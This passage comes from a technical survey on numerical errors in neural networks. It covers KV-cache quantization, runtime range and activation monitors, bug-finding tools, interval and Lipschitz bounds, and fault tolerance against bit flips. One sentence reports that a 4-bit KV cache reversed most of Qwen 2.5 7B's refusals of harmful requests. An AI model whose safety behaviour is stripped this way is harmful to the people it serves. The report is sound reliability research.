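Muller, Bich and colleagues (2026), in *KVarN*, measured it by quantizing the cache after every block of tokens and computing the next block from the result. They also split the error in a key $k$ into two parts:

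$$\|k - \hat{k}\|^2 = \bigl(\|k\| - \|\hat{k}\|\bigr)^2 + 2\,\|k\|\,\|\hat{k}\|\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

The first part is the error in length, and the second is the error in direction, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. The largest errors were mostly in length, which matters because an attention logit is proportional to the length of the key. If quantization makes a key 10% too long, a logit of 20 becomes 22 and the token's unnormalized weight rises more than sevenfold.

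Restoring the 5% of values with the largest errors to high precision brought the model's output closer to the original than restoring the other 95%. Muller and colleagues therefore rotate each key and value vector, then apply one set of scales to channels and another to tokens. The token scales preserve the vectors' lengths, which rotation alone does not.

The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems. Each quantized cache uses about 2.3 bits per value, including the scales.

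| Cache | Qwen3-4B, AIME24 | Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | Phi-4, AIME24 | Phi-4, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 61.1% | 82.6% | 62.2% | 84.9% |
| KIVI (one set of scales) | 55.5% | 77.8% | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| QuaRot (rotation) | 56.7% | 78.9% | 58.9% | 77.0% |
| KVarN (rotation and two sets of scales) | 60.0% | 79.2% | 61.7% | 84.8% |

AIME24 has only 30 problems, so a difference of 3 points is about one problem. The evidence for Phi-4's gain on MATH500 is much stronger. For Qwen3-4B on MATH500, KVarN scored barely higher than rotation alone and 3.4 points below the 16-bit cache.

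Simple retrieval tests can miss the damage from quantization. In *E8 Lattice Key Quantization for Low-Bit KV-Cache Compression* (2026), retrieval of a single hidden fact was 100% accurate at up to 16K tokens with the 2-bit method and with all the older methods compared with it. On a harder set of eight retrieval tasks, Qwen3-8B with the 2-bit cache from *WUSH-KV* (2026) scored 97.4% at the shortest length and 57.3% at 128K. The paper describes the results as close to BF16 at 4K and 8K, with a larger gap at greater lengths.

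*D-Quant* (2026) reports avoiding such a loss at 2.26 bits per value. Qwen3-8B's average RULER score was 86.5, compared with 87.3 in BF16. The other low-bit methods in the comparison deteriorated rapidly as the context grew.

Some quantization failures depend more on the model than on the context length. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that a 4-bit KV cache reversed 91% to 100% of Qwen 2.5 7B's refusals of harmful requests but at most 14% of Mistral 7B's, and that these rates showed no steady change as the context grew to 8K tokens.

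A quantized cache can score poorly for reasons other than a wrong scale. In one case, an FP8 cache in vLLM reduced long-context retrieval from 91% to 13% on NVIDIA's Hopper chips. According to daily.dev's summary of *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, by Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, this happened because the hardware lost precision when adding up long sums. Adding the numbers in two stages fixed the problem without changing the scales.

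vLLM still recommends FP8 by default for quantized caches. *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, its 2026 comparison of FP8 with 3-bit and 4-bit caches, found that 4-bit caches help in some settings but lose accuracy in others. NVIDIA reports an accuracy loss of less than 1% for its own 4-bit cache format, including on long-context tests.

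## How to detect values outside the expected range

Neither the network nor the GPU flags values outside the expected range, so engineers have to add their own checks. They can check the inputs, the values inside the layers, or the outputs, but only output checks can show whether the output is wrong.

### Checks on the input

The check that needs the least computation compares each input with a schema, a written specification of every field's type, unit and range in the training data. For a language model, the schema also includes the length of the training window in tokens. The comparison takes a few operations per field, which is negligible compared with running the model. It would catch an input of 30 to a network trained on values between −3 and 3.

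For images, a range check can be applied to summary statistics. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) tested a small image classifier on corrupted pictures. A limit on the standard deviation of the pixel values detected 82.4% of images with severely altered contrast, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Range checks miss inputs that are wrong but fall within the limits. A temperature reading of 68 passes a check for −40 to 120 °C even if the sensor sent it in degrees Fahrenheit. Range checks also miss new input formats, such as the extra leading zero that caused Shintani's small transformer to fail.

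### Hooks for NaN and infinity

ML Engineering's *Underflow and Overflow Detection* (2024), a debugging guide, describes a PyTorch tool that checks the weights, inputs and outputs of every module in a model for NaN and infinity. It does this with hooks, which are functions that run automatically after each module. When the tool finds either value, it stops the program and prints the smallest and largest magnitudes from the preceding steps.

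In the guide's example, the language model mT5-small overflows in FP16 on its first batch. The last matrix of a feed-forward block produces a value of 62,700, just below the FP16 limit. Dropout then scales up the values it keeps, which makes the largest one infinite. With a dropout rate of 0.1, 62,700 would become about 69,700. The printed magnitudes show where the growth began, so an engineer can switch that block to FP32.

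The hooks read every tensor again, and the program must wait for each result, so they suit debugging better than a live service. They also miss an overflow inside a module that returns finite numbers, as in the earlier RMSNorm example. Despite the guide's title, the tool does not stop when a value underflows to zero. *DeepStability* (2022), a study of numerical bugs in deep-learning libraries, attributes 47% of the errors to overflow, 34% to loss of precision and 16% to underflow. Loss of precision usually produces no NaN or infinity to detect.

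### Activation ranges and saturation counts

A range monitor records how large each layer's values get on calibration data, then reports live values outside those limits. It doesn't change the values, as clipping would. In a quantized layer, the monitor can also count how many values land on the highest or lowest level. A rising count suggests clipping if the scale is static, but it is little evidence of clipping if the scale is dynamic, because the largest value then always lands on one of those levels. Both checks need an extra pass over each tensor, but monitoring only one request in a hundred avoids 99% of those passes.

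TERMon watches eight numbers per image: two statistics of the input, three of the activations and three of the output probabilities. Sateesan and Dushku divide a false-alarm budget $\alpha$ equally among the $d$ features and between the two ends of each range. The limits are therefore the quantiles

$$\frac{\alpha}{2d} \quad\text{and}\quad 1-\frac{\alpha}{2d}$$

of the values on clean data, with separate limits for each predicted class. For $\alpha = 1\%$ and $d = 8$, they lie at the 0.0625th and 99.9375th percentiles. The table shows how often the monitor flagged an image. The weight errors are random bit flips in FP32 weights, and adversarial images contain small changes designed to fool the classifier.

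| Condition | Images flagged |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 1.03% |
| Weight errors that barely affect accuracy | 1.0–1.1% |
| Weight errors that cut accuracy by 50–74 points | 66.5–100%, average 88.1% |
| Severely altered contrast | 76.2% |
| Severe fog | 15.3% |
| Photographs of house numbers, a subject not in training | 13.6% |
| Successful adversarial images, PGD method | 16.1% |
| Successful adversarial images, FGSM method | 1.3% |

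A flipped exponent bit can make a weight enormous, which produces activations far outside the monitor's limits. Most unfamiliar images produced activations of ordinary size, so the monitor missed them. These results come from one network with about 0.6 million parameters and three random sequences of bit flips.

Because a damaged weight affects every later image, the monitor can require repeated flags before raising an alarm. TERMon raises one when two of the last three images are flagged. If flags on clean images are independent, this rule produces a new false alarm about once in 4,800 images. Requiring flags on four of the last six images reduces that to once in 9.2 million, and would still catch the least visible harmful fault within twelve images 93.6% of the time.

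*RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) sets limits on each neuron's activation and counts how many neurons exceed them. An engineer might raise an alarm when 200 of 2,000 neurons are out of range. AUROC is the probability that a random abnormal input scores higher than a random normal one. Over 12 tabular datasets, RangeAD's AUROC averaged at least 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the best other method. RangeAD added about 2 milliseconds per test set because the network had already computed the activations.

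A good AUROC does not guarantee useful detection at a low false-alarm rate. In the TERMon experiments, the entropy of the output probabilities had an AUROC of 0.836 for the house numbers but detected only 2.8% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. RangeAD scored well even with untrained networks, so its alarms do not necessarily show that an input is outside what a network has learned.

### A monitor for thousands of channels

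Suppose a monitor watches 4,096 channels in one layer of a language model, and each channel's limits exclude 0.1% of normal values. If the channels are independent, the chance that a normal token breaks at least one limit is

$$1 - 0.999^{4096} \approx 98\%$$

Dividing a 1% false-alarm rate among the channels, as TERMon does among its features, leaves a probability of about 1 in 820,000 for each end of each channel's range. A million calibration tokens would contain only about one value beyond each limit, which is too few to set the limit accurately. A rate of 1% per token is also far too high, because almost every 1,000-token document would trigger a false alarm.

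A more practical design sets the alarm for whole documents:

1. Run 10,000 representative documents, covering every length the service accepts. For each channel $c$, record a high percentile $L_c$ of the magnitudes, such as the 99.9th.
2. Run another 10,000 documents. For each one, compute the largest ratio over all tokens $t$ and channels, $r = \max_{t,c} |x_{t,c}|/L_c$.
3. Set the limit on $r$ so that only 10 of these documents exceed it, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per document.
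4. In service, alert an engineer when at least 6 requests in a block of 1,000 exceed the limit.

The second step accounts for channels and tokens that vary together, because it measures their joint maximum directly. In a normal block, one request exceeds the limit on average, and if requests are independent, the chance of six or more is about 0.06%. A service with a million requests a day would get a false alert roughly every two days. A fault that pushes 1% of requests over the limit would trigger an alert in about 93% of blocks.

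The design misses small shifts across many channels, which a count like RangeAD's could detect. The design can also raise false alarms, for example if users start sending documents in a new language. New calibration data would correct this, once someone has checked that the model handles those documents well.

Sink tokens need their own limits because their massive activations distort the percentiles. Suppose the alarm limit for a channel is its 99.9th percentile, and the first token of each document has a value of 3,800 there while other tokens stay below 10. In documents of 500 tokens, first tokens make up 0.2% of the data, so the limit is 3,800, and an ordinary token could reach 500 without triggering an alarm. In documents of 2,000 tokens, first tokens make up only 0.05%, so the limit falls below 10 and every first token triggers an alarm.

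The monitor should set separate limits for first tokens and for any periods or line breaks that act as attention sinks. These limits also need a lower end, because models such as Qwen3-4B depend on the first token's vector, and a missing massive activation can be a fault. Each layer needs its own limits, since massive activations occur only in some layers. The monitor should also count the sinks in each document, because an ordinary token that suddenly becomes one might otherwise pass under the looser limits for sinks.

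### Distance scores and activation patterns

A vector can be unusual even if every entry is within its limits. The Mahalanobis distance measures this for a vector $z$:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average calibration vector and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the entries vary together. If two channels normally rise together, a vector in which only one is high has a large distance. With 4,096 channels, the inverse of $\Sigma$ has 16.8 million entries, and computing each distance takes about that many multiplications. Computing the vector's length takes far fewer, but the monitor has to measure it before RMSNorm removes the scale.

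Distance scores miss unfamiliar inputs that produce familiar activations. With TERMon's eight features, the Mahalanobis distance detected 4.9% of the house numbers at a 1% false-alarm rate. Adding 224 features raised this to 5.4%. Scores based on a model's uncertainty have a similar weakness. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes a model trained on handwritten digits that has very low uncertainty on some pictures of clothing and very high uncertainty on some digits.

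Activation-pattern monitors record which ReLU units are on. The version in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) stores the patterns of correctly classified training images and any patterns that differ from them in only a few units. It issues a warning when an input produces any other pattern.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) tested a later version of the monitor on a network that plans a vehicle's path from camera images. This version cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% while detecting scenes such as darkness, construction sites and ice about as often as before. Some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever gave a warning.

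On/off patterns contain no magnitudes, so a detector that relies on them can miss a very large input. For example, in the one-input ReLU network described earlier, all inputs beyond the last bend have the same pattern, no matter how wrong the output is.

### Attention entropy and zero weights

To detect attention dispersion, a monitor can record each head's attention entropy at several context lengths and compare live values with those recorded at similar lengths. A single limit for all lengths would not work, because normal entropy can also rise with length. The monitor can also count attention weights that have underflowed to zero, excluding those zeroed by the causal mask.

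Flash attention does not store the full table of attention weights, so the monitor has to recompute some of them. Recomputing them for the last 16 tokens of a 131,072-token context adds about 0.02% to the computation for the attention logits.

Entropy does not measure whether a head attends to the right token. NSA, for example, had stable entropy but poor rankings. A count of zero weights is also unreliable by itself for detecting a problem, because ALiBi models can work well with many zeros.

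### Comparison with a higher-precision run

Running the same prompt in BF16 and FP32 exposes errors caused by the number format, though some difference is normal. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared BF16 with FP16 in TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters). The relative difference stayed below 1.3% in every layer, and the first generated token was the same in all 100 tests.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, use this normal rounding error as a yardstick for bugs in serving software, the programs that run a model for its users. They compare each component of the suspect software with a trusted implementation of the same model, which they run in both low precision and FP32. The error ratio is

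$$R = \frac{\|X_T - Y_R\|}{\|X_R - Y_R\| + \epsilon}$$

where $X_T$ is the suspect component's output, $X_R$ and $Y_R$ are the trusted outputs in low precision and FP32, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the trusted low-precision output differs from FP32 by 0.02 and the suspect output differs by 0.08, the ratio is 4.

For 99% of correct components, the ratio was at most 1.41, while faulty ones had ratios from 3.13 to 1,094. EKKA searches for the first component after which the ratio stays above 1.5. On 17 known bugs in the serving programs vLLM and SGLang, its list of three suspected components included the faulty one in 80% of single attempts. The AI agents that match up the two programs being compared cost about $30 per case.

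The method needs a trusted implementation and a difference that engineers can reproduce, so it is less suitable for finding timing bugs or damaged hardware. It also cannot detect an input outside the training range when the arithmetic is correct, because both runs then compute the same wrong answer.

### Finding numerical bugs before deployment

Static analysis looks for possible numerical failures without running a network. *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (2023) describes RANUM, a tool that calculates the interval of possible values at every step of the network. It flags any step whose inputs could fall in an invalid range, such as a logarithm whose input could be zero.

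Interval analysis covers many inputs at once but can produce false alarms. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic puts $1 + x - x$ between 0 and 2, although it is always 1. An analyser that doesn't account for the cancellation would flag the expression's logarithm because the computed range includes 0. Tools that run the program avoid this problem but depend on good test inputs, as *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* (2026) notes.

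Fuzzing generates test inputs automatically. In *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions*, Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues (2025) train a small classifier for each of 25 risky functions to predict whether larger or smaller values would make the function fail. The fuzzer then changes the program's input accordingly. They compared this method with two specialized tools, RANUM and GRIST, and three general fuzzers.

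| Tool | Known bugs found, of 79 | Bugs found in 15 GitHub programs | Failures other than NaN or infinity, all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Assertion Fuzzer | 79 | 13 | 4 |
| RANUM | 79 | 3 | 0 |
| GRIST | 78 | 3 | 0 |
| General fuzzers | 23–25 | 3 each | 1 each |

In one program, PyTorch's cosine similarity function replaced a vector length of about $9.2 \times 10^{-9}$ with its minimum of $10^{-8}$. The function then returned a similarity of 0.84 instead of 0.91, an error that a search for NaN would miss. In another program, a numerical bug lowered a tumour detector's score for a brain scan from 0.78 to 0.499, so the program reported no tumour. The fuzzer shows that an input can trigger a bug, but not how often users would send such an input. The developers had confirmed one of the 13 GitHub bugs when the paper appeared.

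Testing for wrong results matters because numerical bugs often cause them. Rathnasuriya, Majoju and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection*, studied 397 bugs and found that 45.1% produced wrong results, 45.6% produced error messages and the rest slowed the program down. They recommend running the same calculation on a CPU and comparing the results.

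### Retrieval probes

A retrieval probe, such as the hidden-fact tests described earlier, checks the model's answer directly. Running it at several context lengths can reveal a failure caused by dispersion, unseen positions or a badly quantized cache, but doesn't identify which one caused it. RoPE Profiler, from Wu and colleagues, can then help examine the effect of position.

Testing takes more compute as inputs get longer. Running 100 probes at each of 8K, 16K, 32K, 64K and 128K tokens requires processing about 25 million tokens in total. Smaller tests use less compute but are less conclusive. Even if 30 probes at one length all succeed, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%.

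Simple probes also miss failures on harder tasks, as the SmolLM3 results with dropout showed. Measuring average loss can't replace tests on those tasks. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) found that faulty GPUs could damage a model during training in ways that its training perplexity did not reflect.

### Delayed detection at Anthropic in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse. None involved inputs beyond the training range. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* summarizes the postmortem the company published that September.

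The first fault sent some short Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for long contexts. It lasted from August 5 to September 4, according to a status notice that Willison (2025) quotes. It affected a small percentage of requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The second fault, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips, corrupted some output from Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.

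The third fault was in top-k selection, the step that keeps only the most probable candidates for the next token. Parts of the calculation ran in BF16 and others in FP32, so they could rank different tokens as most probable. A hidden compiler bug could also make the fast, approximate version of top-k return the wrong candidates. This fault affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

By late August, users were widely sharing examples of poor answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic admitted that its staff had taken too long to notice. The symptoms and their frequency differed between hardware platforms, so users' reports did not point to a single cause.

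Anthropic's evaluations were also not sensitive enough. An average score can hide a fault that affects few requests. If a fault affects 1% of requests and cuts their success rate from 80% to 40%, the overall rate falls by only 0.4 points. In a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically changes the score by about 1.3 points.

Anthropic fixed the faults and promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places, and better tools for investigating user reports without compromising privacy. InfoQ also quotes software developer Mike Hearn, who criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time. Such a test could compare approximate top-k with an exact version on the same scores. Activation limits would probably have missed the top-k error because it occurred after the model's last layer.

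## How to bound values, and what a bound guarantees

A monitor detects a value after it has left its expected range. Engineers can also prove that a value will never exceed a limit, or build the network to enforce one. Such a limit can guarantee that every number stays representable in its format, that the output stays within known bounds, or that the answer stays correct. Most methods guarantee only the first, the second, or both.

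A bounded output can still be badly wrong. The sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues trained on $x^2$ can never return much more than 23, but the correct answer for an input of 30 is 900. The LayerNorm theorems described earlier also prove that a network's average prediction is bounded, but they don't guarantee that it is accurate.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation calculates limits on a network's output from limits on its input. It replaces each number with an interval and carries the intervals through the network one operation at a time. Take $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b)$, with $a$ and $b$ both between 0 and 1:

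1. $2a$ lies in $[0, 2]$.
2. $-b$ lies in $[-1, 0]$.
3. Their sum lies in $[-1, 2]$.
4. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the result lies in $[0, 2]$.

If $a$ can be as large as 10, the same steps give $[0, 20]$. One calculation covers every input within the stated limits, and only those. An $a$ of 15 can produce an output of 30, so a system that relies on the bound also has to check that its inputs are within the limits.

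For a whole layer with weight matrix $W$ and bias $b$, suppose each input $i$ lies within $r_i$ of a centre $c_i$. The outputs before the nonlinearity then lie in

$$Wc + b \pm |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The method is cheap. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) puts the cost of all the bounds at about four runs of the network, while the cost of methods based on linear bounds grows with the number of inputs.

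The bounds in the ReLU example are exact, but interval bounds are usually too wide, because the method does not track how values depend on one another. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of adding $1 + x + 2y$ to $1 - x - 2y + z$, where each variable lies between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives $[-5, 9]$. But $x$ and $y$ cancel, so the sum is $2 + z$, which lies in $[1, 3]$.

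This looseness builds up with depth. Suppose each layer rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees, and both numbers start between −1 and 1. After eight layers the pair has made a full turn, so both numbers return to their starting values. But interval propagation draws a new upright box around the rotated one at every layer, and each new box is about 1.41 times as wide as the last. After eight layers, the calculated interval for each number is $[-16, 16]$.

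Krukowski and colleagues prove a similar result for layers of $n$ units that apply random rotations. Each layer widens the intervals by a factor of about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$, while the true range does not grow with depth. With 100 units and ten layers, the calculated limit is about a billion and the true limit is about 8. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) found that in networks trained to have tight interval bounds, tightness fell rapidly as depth increased up to seven layers.

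Krukowski and colleagues recommend affine arithmetic, which records how each value depends on the inputs. It is exact for linear layers, but each ReLU whose input can change sign adds an error term. The bounds are much tighter but take more computation.

Interval bounds can also cover texts of any length. In a Mamba layer, where each entry of the state decays separately, an entry that keeps 99% of its value at each step and receives inputs between 0.9 and 1.1 never exceeds 110. Xie and Alanwar (2026) prove in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* that repeating the update in such layers adds no looseness to the intervals calculated for each token.

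The same method fails for a state that rotates. Xie and Alanwar analyse a two-entry state that turns by 45 degrees and shrinks to 85% of its length at every step. If its inputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01, its length never exceeds 0.047, but after 100 steps the interval bound on each entry is about 2 million. Bounding the state with a disk instead of a box prevents this growth.

A bound on the state does not ensure good predictions. In the Mamba-2 model that Lu and colleagues measured, the state norm was nearly constant beyond 16K tokens, but the model predicted text very poorly.

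### Lipschitz limits

A Lipschitz limit restricts how fast the output can change. A function $f$ has Lipschitz bound $K$ if, for every pair of inputs,

$$\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\| \le K\,\|x_1 - x_2\|$$

For a matrix, the smallest such $K$ is its spectral norm. ReLU has a bound of 1, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is a bound for a ReLU network. Three layers with norms of 2, 3 and 1.5 give $K = 9$, so changing the input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.09. This product grows quickly with depth. Twelve layers, each with a norm of 2, give a bound of 4,096.

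For a classifier, a Lipschitz bound can guarantee that small changes to an input do not change its class. Let $m$ be the top class's lead over a rival and $L$ a Lipschitz bound for that lead. The rival cannot win at any input within distance $\varepsilon$ if

$$m > L\varepsilon$$

With $m = 1.2$ and $L = 3$, the guarantee holds up to a distance of 0.4.

The test guarantees only that the predicted class stays the same, even if that class is wrong. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), the real-number version of the test certified 46.1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Only 36.0% were both certified and correctly classified, so about 10% were certified but misclassified.

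Lipschitz bounds also become weaker farther from the training data. With a Lipschitz constant of $K = 9$, the output for an input at a distance of 1,000 from the nearest training example could differ from that example's output by as much as 9,000.

Ordinary attention has no Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs, so Newhouse, Hess and colleagues changed the architecture in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025). They removed the normalization layers, divided attention logits by $d_{\text{head}}$ instead of its square root, and replaced each residual addition with a weighted average of the old vector and the block's output. They also limited the norm of each weight matrix after every training step.

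The table shows results for models with 145 million parameters. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly, and the last column gives the largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
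| Weight norms up to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

Matching the standard model's accuracy took four times as many tokens and raised the bound to $10^{264}$, which is too large to store in FP32 and guarantees nothing useful. The largest activation was still only 160, which fits even in FP8 E4M3 without scaling, while the standard model's reached 148,480, which overflows in FP16. But the 160 was measured on one batch, so another input could produce a larger value.

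### When proofs about real numbers fail in floating point

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a deployed network rounds its results at almost every step. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes how to search for inputs that break the guarantees of verifiers that ignore rounding.

Murray tested a certifier that uses the Lipschitz condition above. The certifier has a formal proof of correctness and does its own calculations in exact arithmetic. On three image classifiers running in FP32, Murray still found pairs of inputs that the same network classified differently although the certifier had ruled this out. The certified distances for these pairs were from about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. For the pairs found in FP16, they were between 0.0004 and 0.009. People normally use this certifier at distances of 0.141 to 0.3,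 where Murray found no counterexample for any test image.

The certificates held at normal distances only because the rounding errors were small, and these errors grow with the values inside the network. To show this, Murray modified the models so that one layer produced very large values and the next cancelled them. This leaves the certificates unchanged in real-number arithmetic, but in FP32 the rounding errors remain. The modified digit classifier was almost as accurate as the original (98.33% compared with 98.40%). Of its 9,549 certificates at the normal distance, the search found 24 that were false and may have missed others.

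Murray's own certifier subtracts a bound $E$ on the total rounding error and requires

$$m - L\varepsilon - E > 0$$

This formula is valid only if nothing overflows, so the certifier first bounds the length of each layer's output:

$$r_\ell = \|W_\ell\|\,r_{\ell-1} + \|b_\ell\|$$

Here $r_0$ is the input's length plus $\varepsilon$. The certifier then checks that no sum in the next layer can exceed the format's largest number, with an allowance for rounding. If the check passes, every value stays representable for every input within the certified distance.

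These limits can also be too cautious. Suppose $r_0$ is 30, every layer has a norm of 2 and there are no biases. The limit is 7,680 after eight layers and 122,880 after twelve. The second figure is above the FP16 maximum, so the check could fail even if the real activations never exceeded 100.

Accounting for rounding reduced the share of certified CIFAR-10 images from 46.1% to 18.9%. Measuring part of the error with an additional 64-bit run raised the share to 33.0%. On the other five models, accounting for rounding without this extra run lowered the share by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points. The method certified no images in FP16.

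The order of additions also affects the result. In FP16, $(2{,}048 + 1) + 1$ gives 2,048, but $2{,}048 + (1 + 1)$ gives 2,050. The order can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that interval bounds can contain the correct real-number result but not the output of the deployed network. The bounds hold in deployment if they follow the deployed network's precision, rounding rules and order of operations.

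Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on networks designed to behave differently depending on these details, and none was reliable for deployed networks. Xie and Alanwar likewise limit their guarantees to real arithmetic, so these do not cover a model running in FP32.

### Limits on attention logits

Attention logits can grow so large during training that the loss becomes unstable. Query-key normalization (QK norm), which Henry and colleagues introduced in 2020, prevents this by normalizing every query and key before multiplying them. RMSNorm without learned gains gives each vector a length of at most $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. The dot product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so

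$$|s_{ij}| = \frac{|q_i \cdot k_j|}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \le \frac{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\,\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$$

With a head dimension of 128, every logit stays between about −11.3 and 11.3. This holds for every input, and at every position because RoPE does not change a vector's length. Learned gains can multiply the limit by up to the largest query gain times the largest key gain. If both are 2, the limit rises to about 45.

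As shown earlier, any fixed limit on the logits guarantees that attention disperses in a long enough context, and a tighter limit makes it disperse at shorter lengths. With a limit of 11.3, a token that matches the query perfectly gets less than half the attention weight once more than about 82,000 other tokens have a logit of 0. With a million such tokens, its weight is only 0.08. Larger gains or length-dependent scaling can restore its weight, but both raise the limit on the logits.

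QK-clip limits the logits by changing the weights instead. It is part of MuonClip, an optimizer that the AI company Moonshot AI introduced in 2025 and used to train a model with a trillion parameters. If the largest logit $s_{\max}$ in a head exceeds a threshold $\tau$ during training, the method multiplies both the query and key matrices by

$$\sqrt{\tau / s_{\max}}$$

With a threshold of 100 and a largest logit of 400, QK-clip halves the query and key weight matrices, which reduces the 400 to 100. This adds no computation when the trained model runs. However, QK-clip responds only to logits that occur during training, so a new input can still produce a logit above the threshold.

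Soft capping passes each logit through a smooth function that cannot exceed a chosen limit $c$:

$$s' = c\,\tanh(s/c)$$

With $c = 50$, a logit of 10 barely changes, to 9.87, but logits of 200 and 300 become 49.97 and 49.999. The token with the logit of 300 would have received practically all the weight without the cap, but now receives only about 3% more than the other, and in BF16 both logits round to 50. The cap keeps the logits finite and in the right order, apart from ties caused by rounding, but it can remove a difference that the answer depends on.

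Newhouse and colleagues trained their models without QK norm or soft capping. Limiting the weights may therefore replace both, though this evidence comes from models with at most 145 million parameters.

### Range restriction against hardware faults

A fault in a chip or its memory can flip a bit and change a number enormously. In BF16, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Range restriction limits the damage by recording each layer's normal range in advance and correcting any value outside it. Zitao Chen and colleagues developed an early version, Ranger, in 2021. It restricts the outputs of activation functions in convolutional networks, which process images.

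In transformers, faults can also spread through the linear layers inside attention. *Global Clipper* (Sved, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024) extends range restriction to these layers. It measures the ranges on 20% of the training data and replaces every value outside them, including infinity and NaN, with zero.

Sved and colleagues flipped single bits in DINO-DETR, a transformer that finds objects in images. They counted an image as faulty if the flip changed the number of false or missed detections, or produced infinity or NaN. With the Global Clipper method, the share of faulty images fell to nearly 0% for faults in activations and to below about 3% for faults in weights. On a driving dataset, weight faults reduced the model's average precision from 86.9 to 81.6, and Global Clipper restored it.

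Setting out-of-range values to zero worked less well in a related model, Lite-DETR. Sved and colleagues still did this for activation functions, but in the attention layers they moved such values to the nearest limit. This hybrid reduced the share of faulty images under activation faults from 4.5% to 0.5%.

Whether to replace an out-of-range value with 0 or with the nearest bound depends on why it is out of range. If the normal range is −5 to 5 and a fault turns 0.3 into $10^{38}$, replacing the faulty value with 0 leaves an error of 0.3, while replacing it with 5 leaves an error of 4.7. But if an unusual image produces a genuine value of 5.2, replacing it with 5 leaves an error of only 0.2, while replacing it with 0 leaves an error of 5.2. In a language model, the recorded ranges should also include the massive activations of sink tokens.

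Bounded activations can still lead to wrong answers. *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Iurada, Cavagnero et al., 2024) simulated faults in a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Its method, ReLUMax, stores the largest output of each ReLU layer during training and later sets anything above it to zero. The table gives the share of faults that caused a critical error, meaning that at least 1% of pixels changed class or that a whole class appeared or disappeared.

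| Protection | Computer-generated scenes | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 23.1% |
| Fixed limit of 6 | 12.2% | 23.1% |
| ReLUMax | 5.3% | 13.0% |

ReLUMax did much better than a fixed limit, but 13% of faults still caused critical errors on the real photographs. A corrupted value can be wrong without exceeding the training maximum, and zero may not be the right replacement.

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) can catch some errors inside the normal range because it protects each number separately. It divides all possible values into a few ranges. When the memory stores a block of numbers, it also stores a short error-correcting code for the range of each one. If a number later falls in a different range, the hardware replaces it with a typical value from the original range.

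Suppose a bit flip turns 3 into 12. An activation limit of 20 would miss this error. In one of the range tables that Ko and colleagues describe, 3 belongs to the range from 2 to 4, so RangeGuard would return 2, reducing the error from 9 to 1.

In simulations, the accuracy of an unprotected Llama model with 1 billion parameters dropped sharply at about one flipped bit in 10 billion. With RangeGuard, the model kept nearly its normal accuracy up to one in a million. RangeGuard's code fits into the 16 check bits that current GPU memory already has for every 256 bits of data. Ko and colleagues estimate that it would slow processing by 0.008% on average, but they did not test it on a manufactured chip.

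Quantized models may gain little from range restriction. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) found that range restriction made no difference in six INT8 convolutional networks, because INT8 inference already clips activations to nearly the same limits.

### Clipping, rejecting or recomputing

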